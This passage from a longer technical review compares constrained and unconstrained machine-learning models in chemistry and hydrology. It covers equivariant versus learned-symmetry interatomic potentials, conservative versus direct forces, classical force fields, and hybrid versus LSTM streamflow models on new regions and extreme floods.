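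Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies and forces but are too slow for most simulations, so modellers train neural networks to reproduce the results. Modellers usually report energy errors in meV (thousandths of an electronvolt, eV) per atom and force errors in meV per ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). Breaking a typical chemical bond takes a few thousand meV.

### Two guarantees that leave the network opaque

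For a potential, equivariance means that rotating a molecule leaves the predicted energy unchanged and rotates the predicted forces with it. An equivariant network guarantees this by using only internal features that rotate in a known way and combining them only through operations that preserve this property.

Conservative forces are calculated as the gradient of a predicted energy. A direct-force model predicts the forces separately. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) note in *The dark side of the forces* that this makes it two to three times faster, but its forces are not guaranteed to be the gradient of any energy.

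Equivariance and energy conservation do not make a network readable, just as conservation of mass does not make the MC-LSTM readable. A network with both constraints still calculates energy using up to hundreds of millions of trained weights.

An example shows what can go wrong with direct forces. Suppose a spring holds an atom near a fixed point in a plane, pulling it back with a force of 10 eV/Å for every ångström of distance. A direct-force model predicts this pull exactly but adds a sideways force 1% as large, always anticlockwise around the fixed point. At a distance of 0.1 Å, the true force is 1,000 meV/Å and the error is only 10 meV/Å.

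An atom circling anticlockwise gets a small forward push throughout each lap. In one lap, the model adds 2π × 0.1 Å × 10 meV/Å, or about 6.3 meV, to an orbit with a total energy of 100 meV. The orbit widens, the sideways force grows with it, and after 11 laps the energy has doubled. A carbon atom would complete those laps in less than a picosecond (a trillionth of a second).

No energy function could produce these forces, because the atom returns to its starting point with more energy than it had when it left. Yet the model is equivariant in the plane, since rotating the atom's position rotates the force with it. A network can therefore be equivariant without conserving energy.

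Bigi and colleagues (2024) measure the violation with the Jacobian, J, a table of how each component of the forces changes with each atomic coordinate. Forces are conservative only if this table is symmetric, so the measure is the relative size of its antisymmetric part:

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

Conservative forces have a λ of 0. The circling atom has a λ of about 0.01, which is within the range of 0.004 to 0.032 that the researchers found for four direct-force models tested on water.

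### What direct forces do to simulated water

The same researchers trained two versions of a network called PET (Point-Edge Transformer) on liquid water. The conservative version had an average force error of 19.4 meV/Å, against 24.8 for the direct version, and an energy error of 0.55 meV per atom, against 1.42. The constraint therefore improved accuracy here, probably in part because a force calculated as a gradient combines information from the surroundings of many atoms, while a direct force uses only the surroundings of one.

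The difference was much larger in simulations. The researchers simulated an isolated body of water, whose total energy should stay constant. The water's temperature held steady with the conservative version but rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond with the direct version, and useful simulations often last thousands of picoseconds. With ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model not trained on this water data, the temperature rose about ten times faster than with the direct version.

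Modellers often hold the temperature steady with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the direct version within about 0.1 degrees of the target, but it slowed the diffusion of water roughly fivefold. Simulations would then have to run longer, cancelling the speed advantage of predicting forces directly.

A gentler thermostat that acts only on the total kinetic energy left diffusion closer to normal and brought the average temperature to within half a degree. But a user who checked only the average would have missed that the oxygen atoms were 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. With ORB, the average was only one degree off, even though hydrogen was 36 degrees too hot and oxygen 70 degrees too cold.

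Bigi and colleagues found a good compromise in a network that outputs both direct and conservative forces. The simulation uses the direct forces at most steps and corrects them with the conservative forces every eighth step. It runs about 20% slower than a simulation that uses direct forces alone, and its results are almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

### Which symmetries can a network learn from data?

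A network without built-in symmetry can learn it from altered copies of the training examples, a technique called data augmentation. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many copies would cover each symmetry finely enough, assuming that energies change substantially over a distance of 0.1 Å.

| Symmetry | Setting | Copies needed |
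|---|---|---|
| Moving the whole structure | Repeating cell, 10 Å on each side | About 1,000,000 |
| Renumbering identical atoms | 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |
| Rotation | Neighbours up to 4 Å away | About 20,000 |
| Inversion through a point | Any structure | 2 |

Nearly all modern networks therefore build in the first two symmetries, even those that modellers call unconstrained. Rotation is the interesting case because a large dataset can cover 20,000 orientations, especially if it already contains similar groups of atoms facing different ways.

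The table has no entry for energy conservation because a model can't learn it from altered copies of a structure. A direct-force model can only learn it approximately, by fitting the forces in many similar structures. Checking the full Jacobian during training would be a more direct way to teach it, but this requires too much computation.

### Unconstrained networks at scale

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues enlarged PET to 730 million parameters and trained it on three collections of crystal structures, the largest of which, OMat24, has more than 110 million. PET learned to handle rotations from randomly rotated examples. The team first trained it to predict forces directly, which is faster, and then to derive them from the predicted energy, which makes them conservative. The final model therefore leaves only rotation and inversion symmetry unconstrained.

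Its strongest equivariant rival on the Matbench Discovery benchmark is *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tests how well a potential identifies stable crystals, measured by an F1 score (maximum 1), and how well it predicts heat conduction. The heat test is harder because it depends on how the forces change as atoms move.

| Model | Rotations | Forces | F1 score for stability | Heat conduction error |
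|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | Built in | Conservative | 0.931 | 0.118 |
| PET | Learned | Conservative | 0.924 | 0.119 |
| eSEN | Built in | Conservative | 0.925 | 0.170 |
| NequIP | Built in | Conservative | 0.906 | 0.125 |
| EquiformerV2 | Built in | Direct | 0.917 | 1.771 |
| ORB v2 | Learned | Direct | 0.880 | 1.734 |

PET matches the equivariant models on both tests, so a model can now learn rotational symmetry from data without losing much accuracy. The two direct-force models identify stable crystals reasonably well but fail at predicting heat conduction, whether or not they have rotational symmetry built in.

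The table exaggerates the effect of direct forces, though, because EquiformerV3 also predicts energies that vary more smoothly than EquiformerV2's, which helps with heat conduction. PET gives a fairer comparison because one network produces both kinds of force. Using its direct forces raises the heat conduction error from 0.119 to 0.197, a clear but limited loss of accuracy. The PET researchers also found that non-equivariant models need a more careful numerical procedure in this test, which can more than halve their error.

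Equivariance still seems to reduce the compute needed for training. Liao and colleagues report that EquiformerV3, which has only about 30 million parameters, took 5,700 GPU-hours to train, compared with 20,500 for PET. But equivariance does not guarantee low training compute. UMA-M-1.1, which is also equivariant, took more than 129,000 GPU-hours and scored slightly lower than EquiformerV3 on every test.

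On the SPICE dataset, which contains drug-like molecules, protein fragments and water, unconstrained networks catch up with equivariant ones as they grow. Bigi and colleagues (2026) trained two unconstrained PET models, with 14 million and 190 million parameters, and compared them with small and large versions of the equivariant eSEN. All four models use conservative forces. The table gives force errors in meV/Å for four of the seven test sets.

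| Test set | eSEN, small | PET, small | eSEN, large | PET, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules (PubChem) | 6.10 | 6.79 | 4.21 | 3.53 |
| Pairs of amino acids | 3.04 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| Amino acids in water | 5.76 | 8.78 | 3.68 | 4.37 |
| Water | 3.88 | 6.11 | 2.50 | 3.05 |

Among the small models, eSEN has the lower force error on six of the seven test sets. Among the large ones, PET has the lower force error on five and the lower energy error on all seven. PET made three times as many passes through the training data as eSEN, but the researchers estimate from the models' speeds that training the large versions took about the same amount of computation. They also find that PET offers an excellent trade-off between accuracy and speed.

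### How equivariance can reduce accuracy

Atoms obey rotational symmetry exactly, so in principle equivariance excludes no correct model. But the shortcuts that make equivariant networks computationally practical can exclude some correct models. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* for properties with complicated directional patterns.

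Their explanation depends on angular order, which measures how finely a quantity varies with direction. Energy has order 0 and a force has order 1, while describing the electrons around an atom in detail can require order 6 or more. In the simplest equivariant networks, the computation needed to combine features grows with the sixth power of the highest order, so doubling that order requires 64 times as much computation. Designers therefore usually stop at a low order and build higher ones by multiplying low-order features.

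Building high-order features by multiplying low-order ones fails when an atom's surroundings are so symmetrical that the low-order features cancel, leaving nothing to multiply. Atoms in a gold crystal are close to this situation. Abbott and colleagues trained versions of MACE, an equivariant network, on the electronic structure of one arrangement of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. Networks that had to construct high orders by multiplication fitted the training arrangement but often did no better on the others than predicting zero. A version that represented all the required orders directly did generalise, even when it was very small, so the loss came from relying on multiplication rather than from the network's built-in symmetry.

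PET has no such cut-off. Abbott and colleagues trained it to predict several properties of molecules, including their response to electric fields, the magnetic signals that chemists use to identify them, and their electron density. It matched or improved on published reference models with less computation, and it needed less memory than the equivariant ones. Larger versions also violated rotational symmetry less. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) provides metrics for such violations and cites earlier work in which the violations were negligible compared with the models' ordinary errors.

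### Do equivariant networks improve faster with scale?

PET's results support the wider argument that scale can replace built-in knowledge. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted a curve to the lowest error that each kind reached with a given amount of computation C:

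error = F × C^(−γ)

F and γ are constants for each kind of network. A larger γ means extra computation reduces the error faster. To halve the error, a network needs 2^(1/γ) times as much computation.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | γ | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple message-passing network | Learned | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Built in, order 1 | 0.173 | 55 times |
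| GemNet-OC | Built in through distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Built in, order 2 or higher | 0.403 | 6 times |

If these curves continued, the advantage of equivariant networks would keep growing. Raising the highest angular order within eSEN from 2 to 4 also increased γ. This is better evidence than the comparison between networks because far fewer other things changed. Penalising the unconstrained network for violating the symmetry did not improve its γ.

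The unconstrained network in the scaling study was a basic one, which helps explain how PET can keep up. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had tried standard transformers, the type of network behind language models, but found them unstable at larger sizes. PET uses transformer layers and evidently makes much better use of scale. Each model in the study also had to fit in the memory of a single GPU. The value 0.142 therefore describes one simple design. The study shows that a poor unconstrained network falls further behind as computation grows, but not that every unconstrained network must.

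In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared networks that were more closely matched, a standard transformer and an equivariant one. Both predicted the motion of colliding solid objects, which is a different problem from molecular modelling but obeys the same spatial symmetries. With limited data, the equivariant transformer was far more accurate. Data augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer was trained on the examples enough times.

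With unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the standard transformer's error throughout a thousandfold range of computation. The fitted curves imply that near the middle of this range, the standard transformer needs about 12 times as much computation to reach the same error. But Brehmer and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, and two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. Graphics processors run standard transformers more efficiently, so much of the equivariant model's advantage could disappear in practice.

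These studies favour equivariance when computation is the limit, even with plenty of data. The best large potentials suggest that a well-designed unconstrained network can reach about the same final accuracy if it is trained for longer. Equivariant designs have also kept improving. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equivariant DPA4-Pro has a force error of 42.7 meV/Å on OMat24, compared with 43.5 for the smaller version of EquiformerV3, and took less than a third of the time to train.

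### When low test error is misleading

A potential with learned rotations needs some care in use, as Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues show with titanium. In one of titanium's possible crystal structures, the atoms are in an unstable but perfectly symmetrical arrangement. An equivariant network predicts exactly zero force there, so the atoms stay put. PET's tiny symmetry errors push the atoms out of this arrangement, and the crystal settles into a different structure. This can help someone looking for a stable material, but not someone who wants to study the original structure.

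The researchers also let PET adjust 256,963 crystals until the forces nearly vanished. With conservative forces, 70% of the crystals kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å and 88% to within 0.1 Å. With direct forces, those shares fell to 16% and 81%. Users can reduce these errors by averaging the predictions over many rotations, or remove them by forcing the crystal to keep a known symmetry.

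Predicting forces directly can make a model worse at calculating material properties even when it lowers the error on a force test. On crystals from the Alexandria database, an early version of the large PET had an average force error of 12.5 meV/Å with direct forces and 21.3 meV/Å with conservative ones. But in calculations of how strongly materials resist shearing, the average error was 23.0 gigapascals with direct forces and 8.7 with conservative ones. The Alexandria test overlapped considerably with the training data, and the direct version did worse on most of the other force tests.

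Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, propose checking such properties without quantum-mechanical reference data. Their 14 tests check whether a potential meets exact requirements of physics. One test rotates a cluster of atoms and checks whether the forces rotate with it. Another pushes one atom along one direction and measures the change in force on a second, then swaps their roles. If the forces are conservative, the two changes must be equal. A third runs a simulation forwards, reverses all the velocities and checks whether the atoms return to where they started.

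They applied the tests to 64 pretrained potentials and found that potentials with comparable reported accuracy differed in quality by up to a factor of a hundred. With further training, one potential became more accurate on its reference data, but its energy surface deteriorated until simulations failed. The tests complement accuracy benchmarks but cannot replace them, because a crude model made of perfect springs would satisfy most of the requirements and could still get the chemistry badly wrong.

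So data can largely replace built-in rotational symmetry, at least for large models whose users check for symmetry errors. Conservative forces remain necessary for simulations that must conserve energy, and they are the safer choice for vibrations and elasticity. Direct forces are still valuable early in training and for most steps of a simulation that is regularly corrected. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti expect the side effects of direct forces to shrink as models become more accurate, and PET's fairly good heat conduction score is consistent with that.

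### The readable end

Chemists had readable potentials long before neural networks. A classical molecular force field adds up a few kinds of terms:

energy = Σ ½k(r − r₀)² over bonds
+ Σ ½h(θ − θ₀)² over angles
+ Σ t[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] over twists around bonds
+ Σ (A/d¹² − B/d⁶ + C·q₁q₂/d) over pairs of atoms that are not closely bonded

In this formula, r is the length of a bond, θ the angle between two bonds, φ a twist angle, and d the distance between two atoms with charges q₁ and q₂. The other letters are parameters, such as a bond's preferred length r₀ and its stiffness k. The formula depends only on distances and angles, and the forces are its gradient, so it satisfies both constraints automatically. A chemist can look up how much of a molecule's energy comes from one stretched bond or from the attraction between two charges.

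Traditionally, experts sorted atoms into types and compiled tables of force-field parameters for them. Espaloma and Grappa replace the tables with a neural network that computes the parameters from the bonds between atoms. Training adjusts the network until the force field's formula reproduces quantum-mechanical results. Espaloma and Grappa are the closest chemical counterparts of a hybrid hydrological model with fixed parameters. The network runs only once per molecule and does not take the atoms' positions as input, so it cannot adjust the parameters during a simulation. The simulation runs at the speed of an ordinary force field.

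But better parameters cannot change the formula's basic shape. The table uses an illustrative bond that needs 4 eV to break and has a stiffness of 32 eV/Å². It compares the bond's energy under the spring formula with its energy under a Morse curve, a simple and more realistic description of a bond that weakens as it stretches.

| Stretch beyond the preferred length | Spring formula | Morse curve |
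|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Å | 0.16 eV | 0.13 eV |
| 0.5 Å | 4.0 eV | 1.6 eV |
| 2.0 Å | 64 eV | 3.9 eV |

The spring never breaks, so a force field of this form cannot simulate a chemical reaction. It is also slightly wrong at room temperature, where such a bond often stretches or shrinks by up to about 0.05 Å. Even with the best choice of stiffness and preferred length, the spring's force is wrong by at least 120 meV/Å somewhere in that range. More data cannot reduce this approximation error. By comparison, the large PET has average force errors below 5 meV/Å on every SPICE test set. A cubic term would improve the spring but would add a parameter for each bond. Fixed charges are another limitation, because a real atom's electrons shift when its surroundings change.

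The example shows where the loss comes from but not how large it is for whole molecules. To measure that, researchers would have to train Espaloma or Grappa and a neural potential on the same molecules. The SPICE comparison by Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues includes only neural networks.

Linear potentials, another simple option, describe each atom's surroundings with a list of numbers and add these up using trained weights. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti write that linear models and similar simple methods are accurate and fast on small datasets made for one application, while graph neural networks do better on large and varied ones. Linear potentials are not always readable, though, because the descriptions can be long and abstract.

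Speed used to be a strong reason to accept a simple formula, but that advantage is shrinking in materials science. Li and colleagues designed DPA4C, a family of equivariant networks in which every learned function of a pair of atoms depends only on their distance and elements, so the software can calculate these functions in advance and look them up during a simulation. The next table shows errors on OMat24 and how many atoms one graphics processor can advance by one step per second.

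| Model | Parameters | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Atoms per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | 30 million | 10.4 | 43.5 | 430 |
| MACE-Omat-Medium | 9.1 million | 16.3 | 78.4 | 11,500 |
| DPA4C-Plus | 1.5 million | 17.0 | 98.6 | 2.2 million |
| NEP89 | 0.98 million | 85.5 | 269.9 | 8.6 million |
| DPA4C-Nano | 0.03 million | 33.0 | 140.1 | 16.5 million |

The models ran in different simulation software, so small differences in speed mean little, but these differences are very large. On the same hardware, DPA4C-Nano is also 1.8 times as fast for diamond and 2.5 times as fast for copper as MEAM, a classical formula for metals and similar solids. Li and colleagues compared the two only on speed, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using MEAM. DPA4C-Nano is small, but it isn't readable. A person could plot its functions of distance,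 but a neural network then combines their results into an energy.

A classical force field still has the advantage that a chemist can trace its energy to named terms. Those terms should be interpreted with the same caution as the stores in a hydrological model. When a molecule twists around a bond, the distance between the charged atoms at its ends also changes, so the twist and charge terms can partly compensate for each other. Training on total energies and forces may therefore not determine how much of the energy belongs to each term.

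## Does structure help when data are scarce or conditions are new?

Hydrologists usually test a streamflow model on the rivers it was trained on, but in different years. This mostly measures how well the model reproduces relationships already in the training data, which flexible networks do very well. Structure should matter more where the data do not determine the prediction, but such cases are often too rare to affect an average score.

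Suppose an unconstrained model has a squared error of 1.0 on each of 999 ordinary days and 60 on the day of a major flood, while a structured model has squared errors of 1.1 and 30. The unconstrained model has the lower average squared error, 1.06 against 1.13, although its squared error on the flood day is twice as large.

Conditions can also be new in different ways. In a new catchment, the weather may be ordinary, but the model has to infer from the catchment's attributes how the land responds to it. A model predicting a record flood on a well-measured river has to extend a known relationship beyond the range of its training data. A warmer climate changes many inputs everywhere at once. The evidence that structure helps is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

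### Rivers without gauges

Researchers commonly use two tests of how well a model works in new places. In the easier one, they leave random catchments out of training, so most test catchments still have neighbours in the training data. In the harder one, they leave out every catchment in a large region.

*The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions* (Feng, Beck and colleagues, 2023) reports both tests in the US. It compares an LSTM with the sixteen-copy differentiable HBV, using two weather datasets. The table shows median NSEs.

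| Catchments left out | Weather data | LSTM | Hybrid, fixed parameters | Hybrid, two parameters vary daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maurer | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| Random | Daymet | 0.66 | – | 0.69 |
| Whole regions | Maurer | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Whole regions | Daymet | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

When whole regions were excluded from training and the models used Daymet weather data, the hybrid left 16% less variation unexplained than the LSTM. Most of that lead remained when the hybrid's parameters were fixed, so most of it did not depend on a network adjusting the equations every day.

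The difference was larger for ten-year trends in high flows. With random catchments left out, the LSTM's predicted trends matched the observed ones with an R² of 0.76. With whole regions left out, its R² fell to 0.27, while the hybrid's stayed at about 0.77. The LSTM underestimated the change in catchments that were becoming wetter. The hybrid had no such advantage for low flows, possibly because HBV's groundwater stores are too simple.

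Feng and colleagues attribute the hybrid's lead to the fact that attributes such as soil or slope can affect its flow predictions only by changing HBV's parameters. An LSTM mixes attributes with weather at nearly every step, which gives it more ways to learn a relationship that holds only in the training regions. Maps of one of the hybrid's parameters support this explanation, because they looked broadly similar whether or not a region was in the training data.

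Poudel and Steinschneider's experiments suggest that such networks often use attributes to identify a catchment's location and then predict that it will behave like nearby catchments. That should work poorly when the training data include no catchments nearby. Some of the hybrid's accuracy in new regions may therefore come from HBV's equations, which give realistic responses to rain over a wide range of parameter values. But structure does not always help in new places. Xia's CaRT+ lost more accuracy than the LSTMs in US and Australian catchments left out of training.

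### The same test between continents

In *Deep dive into hydrologic simulations at global scale* (Feng, Beck and colleagues, 2024), the same research group extended the comparison to 3,753 catchments around the world. They mainly reported the Kling-Gupta efficiency, or KGE:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (v − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, b is the ratio of their means, and v is the ratio of their variability relative to the mean. A perfect model scores 1. The table gives median KGEs, using the better hybrid version where the two differed.

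| Test | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Same catchments, other years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random catchments left out | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| All of Europe left out | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| All of South America left out | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The LSTM is more accurate than the structured model until a whole continent is left out of the training data. The ranking then reverses for Europe and South America. The European result is more useful, because neither model predicts South American rivers well. In South America, the version of the structured model with fixed parameters also did better than the one whose parameters change daily, which seems to have overfitted the other continents.

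HBV does not represent glaciers or frozen soil, which makes the hybrid less accurate in some climates. In familiar polar catchments, the median KGE was 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.62 for the hybrid. In familiar cold catchments, it was 0.78 and 0.71. Snow gauges also tend to catch too little snow, and the LSTM can learn to correct this error, while a mass-conserving model cannot.

Both kinds of model did worst in arid catchments, where the hybrid has additional problems. HBV's lowest store releases water in proportion to its contents, so it can't represent a river that dries up completely. HBV also leaves out reservoirs and irrigation, which strongly affect rivers in places such as eastern Brazil. Feng and colleagues call the physical structure a "double-edged sword" because it limits overfitting when it is essentially correct but reduces accuracy when it omits an important process.

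### What hybrids add to an average of LSTMs

People who need a forecast can combine different kinds of model. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, trained an LSTM and a newer version of the hybrid on each of three weather datasets and averaged the predictions for 531 US catchments.

| Test | Median NSE, three LSTMs | Median NSE, three LSTMs and three hybrids | Reduction in unexplained variation |
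|---|---|---|---|
| Same catchments, other years | 0.808 | 0.818 | 5% |
| Whole regions left out | 0.656 | 0.701 | 13% |

In tests on random new catchments, adding the hybrids raised the NSE by 0.02 to 0.03. The best combinations, some of which included further training runs, reached an NSE of about 0.83 in other years, 0.79 in random new catchments and 0.70 in new regions.

Averaging two models whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2. The variance therefore falls by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 20% when it is 0.6. Extra LSTMs tend to make similar errors, so averaging them helps less. When Li and colleagues increased the number of training runs per model from three to ten in the test on familiar catchments, scores rose only slightly and the gaps between the combinations hardly changed. The benefit of adding hybrids therefore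 did not come only from averaging more models. In new regions, the hybrids alone were also more accurate than the LSTMs alone.

Averaging across the three weather datasets tended to help the hybrid most in the familiar catchments where the LSTM had beaten it. This suggests that errors in the weather data were reducing the hybrid's accuracy. An LSTM can learn to correct such errors, for example when an area's rain records tend to be a day late. But a correction learned in one region may be wrong in another, which would help to explain why the LSTM's lead disappears in unfamiliar regions.

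These three studies come from the group that develops the differentiable HBV, so its members have a reason to want it to perform well. Li and colleagues took their LSTM settings from another group's published work, which makes a poorly tuned baseline less likely. However, they trained the hybrids on 671 catchments and the LSTMs on 531. Training the hybrid on the smaller set gave similar results in familiar catchments, but they did not report the same check for new regions.

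### Floods larger than any in training

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, removed large floods from the training data. For each of 531 US catchments, they estimated the flow that the river exceeds on average one year in five. They trained on years that stayed below this level and tested on years that exceeded it, with a one-year gap between them.

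Over the whole test period, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and an ordinary HBV 0.64. The researchers also examined 17,580 flood peaks. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid for floods of a size expected at least once every 25 years. For rarer floods, the two were about equally accurate, and the differences between them were smaller than the differences between training runs. For floods rarer than once in 50 years, typical errors were close to 60% for every model. None of the models extrapolated well, so the similar scores are only weak evidence in favor of either design.

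The models failed for different reasons. An LSTM's last layer calculates flow as a weighted sum of its hidden states h₁ to hₙ:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each hidden state is a gate between 0 and 1 multiplied by the hyperbolic tangent of a memory cell, so it always lies between −1 and 1, and the predicted flow cannot exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|. If b is 1 and the weights are 4, −3 and 2, the ceiling is 10 (ignoring the conversion of units), however much rain falls. In this experiment, the ceiling was 83.9 mm a day and the highest prediction was 78.9 mm. In one group of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors had floods above the ceiling.

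The hybrid has no such ceiling, because water that enters its stores must eventually leave. But HBV releases water gradually and has no fast path to the river, so it underestimated peak flows in some intense storms. The network adjusted the runoff parameter β to compensate, but β reached the edge of its permitted range. In other floods, the river carried more water than the recorded rain supplied, perhaps because of faulty records or melting snow that HBV did not reproduce.

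### Does the ceiling disappear with more data?

Removing large floods from the training data makes the ceiling lower than it would be in practice. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) therefore kept every flood when they trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. The ceiling was still only 73 mm a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm and 66 days above the ceiling.

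They then replaced the rain on some wet days with the heavier storms that engineers use to design infrastructure. In the three catchments with the strongest response, a 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than a 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted flow rose by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. In a real catchment, the share of rain that runs off usually rises as more of the ground becomes saturated, so the LSTM's response is implausible.

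The LSTM's highest prediction was 60 mm, even when the researchers gave it 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. One reason is that its input gate kept much of the information about a one-day storm out of the memory cells. Larger networks and more varied data raised the limit but did not remove it.

| Model | Training data | Largest flood in training (mm per day) | Ceiling | Highest flow predicted |
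|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 cells | Switzerland | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Switzerland | 183 | 120 | 75 |
| LSTM, 256 cells | Switzerland and US | 299 | 194 | 110 |
| Hybrid | Switzerland | 183 | None | 144 |

Giving large errors more weight in training raised the smaller network's ceiling to about 101 mm, but the highest predictions did not rise to match it, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Baste and colleagues think better training could still solve the problem. Their storms have no corresponding measured floods, so the experiment shows that the LSTM responds implausibly but not that the hybrid's predictions are accurate. On ordinary test data, the hybrid was less accurate, with a median NSE of 0.79.

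### A national flood model with a different result

In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for structure. Their hybrid model, from the group that developed the differentiable HBV, predicts hourly flow in more than 800,000 stretches of river. On 492 well-studied catchments, they compared it with two LSTMs that other researchers had designed for hourly prediction.

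| Model | Median NSE | Bias at high flows | Bias at low flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.710 | 13.4% | 51.4% |
| Hybrid without the fast-runoff module | 0.706 | 14.0% | 50.2% |
| MTS-LSTM | 0.726 | 16.8% | 37.6% |
| MF-LSTM | 0.716 | 15.4% | – |

The LSTMs have slightly higher average scores, but the hybrid has less bias at high flows. For floods rarer than once in 100 years, MTS-LSTM's median error in peak height was 59.4%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower.

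Yang and colleagues also report that their model captured 159% more extreme floods than LSTM-TRoute, a system intended for operational use. This is a weak baseline, because LSTM-TRoute's median NSE on the 492 catchments is 0.457, far below those of the two research LSTMs.

The hybrid's new module for fast runoff probably helps explain why it outperformed the LSTMs here, when the older hybrid only matched them in the test by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues. The module adds a quick path to the river that the older hybrid lacked, and it reduced peak errors for floods of every size. It can't be the whole explanation, because even without it the hybrid had less bias at high flows than either LSTM. Yang and colleagues also kept large floods in the training data, but that should have helped the LSTMs, so it can't explain why they did worse.

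Hourly peaks are also higher than daily averages, which may make the LSTM's ceiling more restrictive. The hybrid divides the land into units of about 7 square kilometres, while each LSTM treats a whole catchment as one unit and so has no information about where in the catchment a storm fell.

The biggest obstacle to a fair comparison is that the hybrid used a newer weather dataset than the LSTMs did. In the 2023 US tests, changing the dataset alone raised the hybrid's score by 0.03 to 0.05. Retraining the two LSTMs on the hybrid's weather data would show how much of its advantage comes from structure. Yang and colleagues also did not test the hybrid on rivers left out of training, so its accuracy on the many stretches without gauges is unknown.

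### Inputs that stay familiar in a warmer climate

River records contain some warming, but none covers a climate several degrees warmer than today's. Climate scientists can simulate such a climate, so they can train a network on a cold climate and test it on a warm one.

The networks that replace the storm rules in climate models often fail such tests. One made large errors in a climate 4 °C warmer than the one it was trained on, and forcing it to conserve energy and water did not help. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) instead looked for input variables that describe the state of the air but whose typical range hardly changes as the planet warms.

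Humidity is the simplest example. Networks usually receive specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of air. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming, so 8 °C of warming raises the upper limit by about 70% and takes many values outside the training range. Relative humidity divides the vapour present by the maximum possible at that temperature. It stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate, and it also helps predict whether dry surroundings will weaken a storm.

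Temperature needs a different transformation. Storms depend on whether air rising from near the surface is lighter than the air around it. The researchers therefore replaced the temperature at each height with the buoyancy this rising air would have there. Buoyancy changes much less with warming than temperature does.

The researchers trained networks on simulations 4 °C colder than a reference climate. They tested the networks on simulations 4 °C warmer than the reference in two atmospheric models, and on the reference climate itself in a third. With the transformed inputs, the networks stayed accurate on stored data from all three models. The researchers fixed the transformations in advance and ranked them without using the warmest simulations, so the result does not come from tuning to the test data.

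This is evidence for building in physical knowledge, but not for readable models, because the network that receives the new inputs is as opaque as before. The method also depends on choosing suitable variables for each process. *CERA* (2025), which tests a later method against these inputs, leaves out radiative heating because it may not depend on the same invariant variables as clouds and rain.

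### One readable formula in materials science

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, tested much simpler models on nine datasets, six on materials or molecules and the others on fish, shellfish and the noise of aircraft wings. For each dataset, they generated 500,000 combinations of the inputs and kept the one most closely correlated with the target. They then used a straight line fitted to that single feature to predict the target.

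For the strength of concrete, for example, one such feature was:

√cement × age^(1/4) / (√fine aggregate × water^(3/2))

Anyone can see from this that more cement and a longer curing time go with stronger concrete, and more water with weaker concrete.

The researchers compared these lines with neural networks and random forests. To test extrapolation, they grouped similar examples into clusters and kept whole clusters out of training. Each score is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the test values, so 0 is perfect and 1 is about as good as predicting the mean.

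| Test | Linear formula | Black-box models | Tests in which the black box won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| New clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The accuracy cost shrinks from 0.34 to 0.04, mainly because the black boxes get much worse outside their training range. The formula gets worse too, and neither kind of model predicts new clusters well. Based on their squared errors, both leave roughly 60% or more of the variation unexplained.

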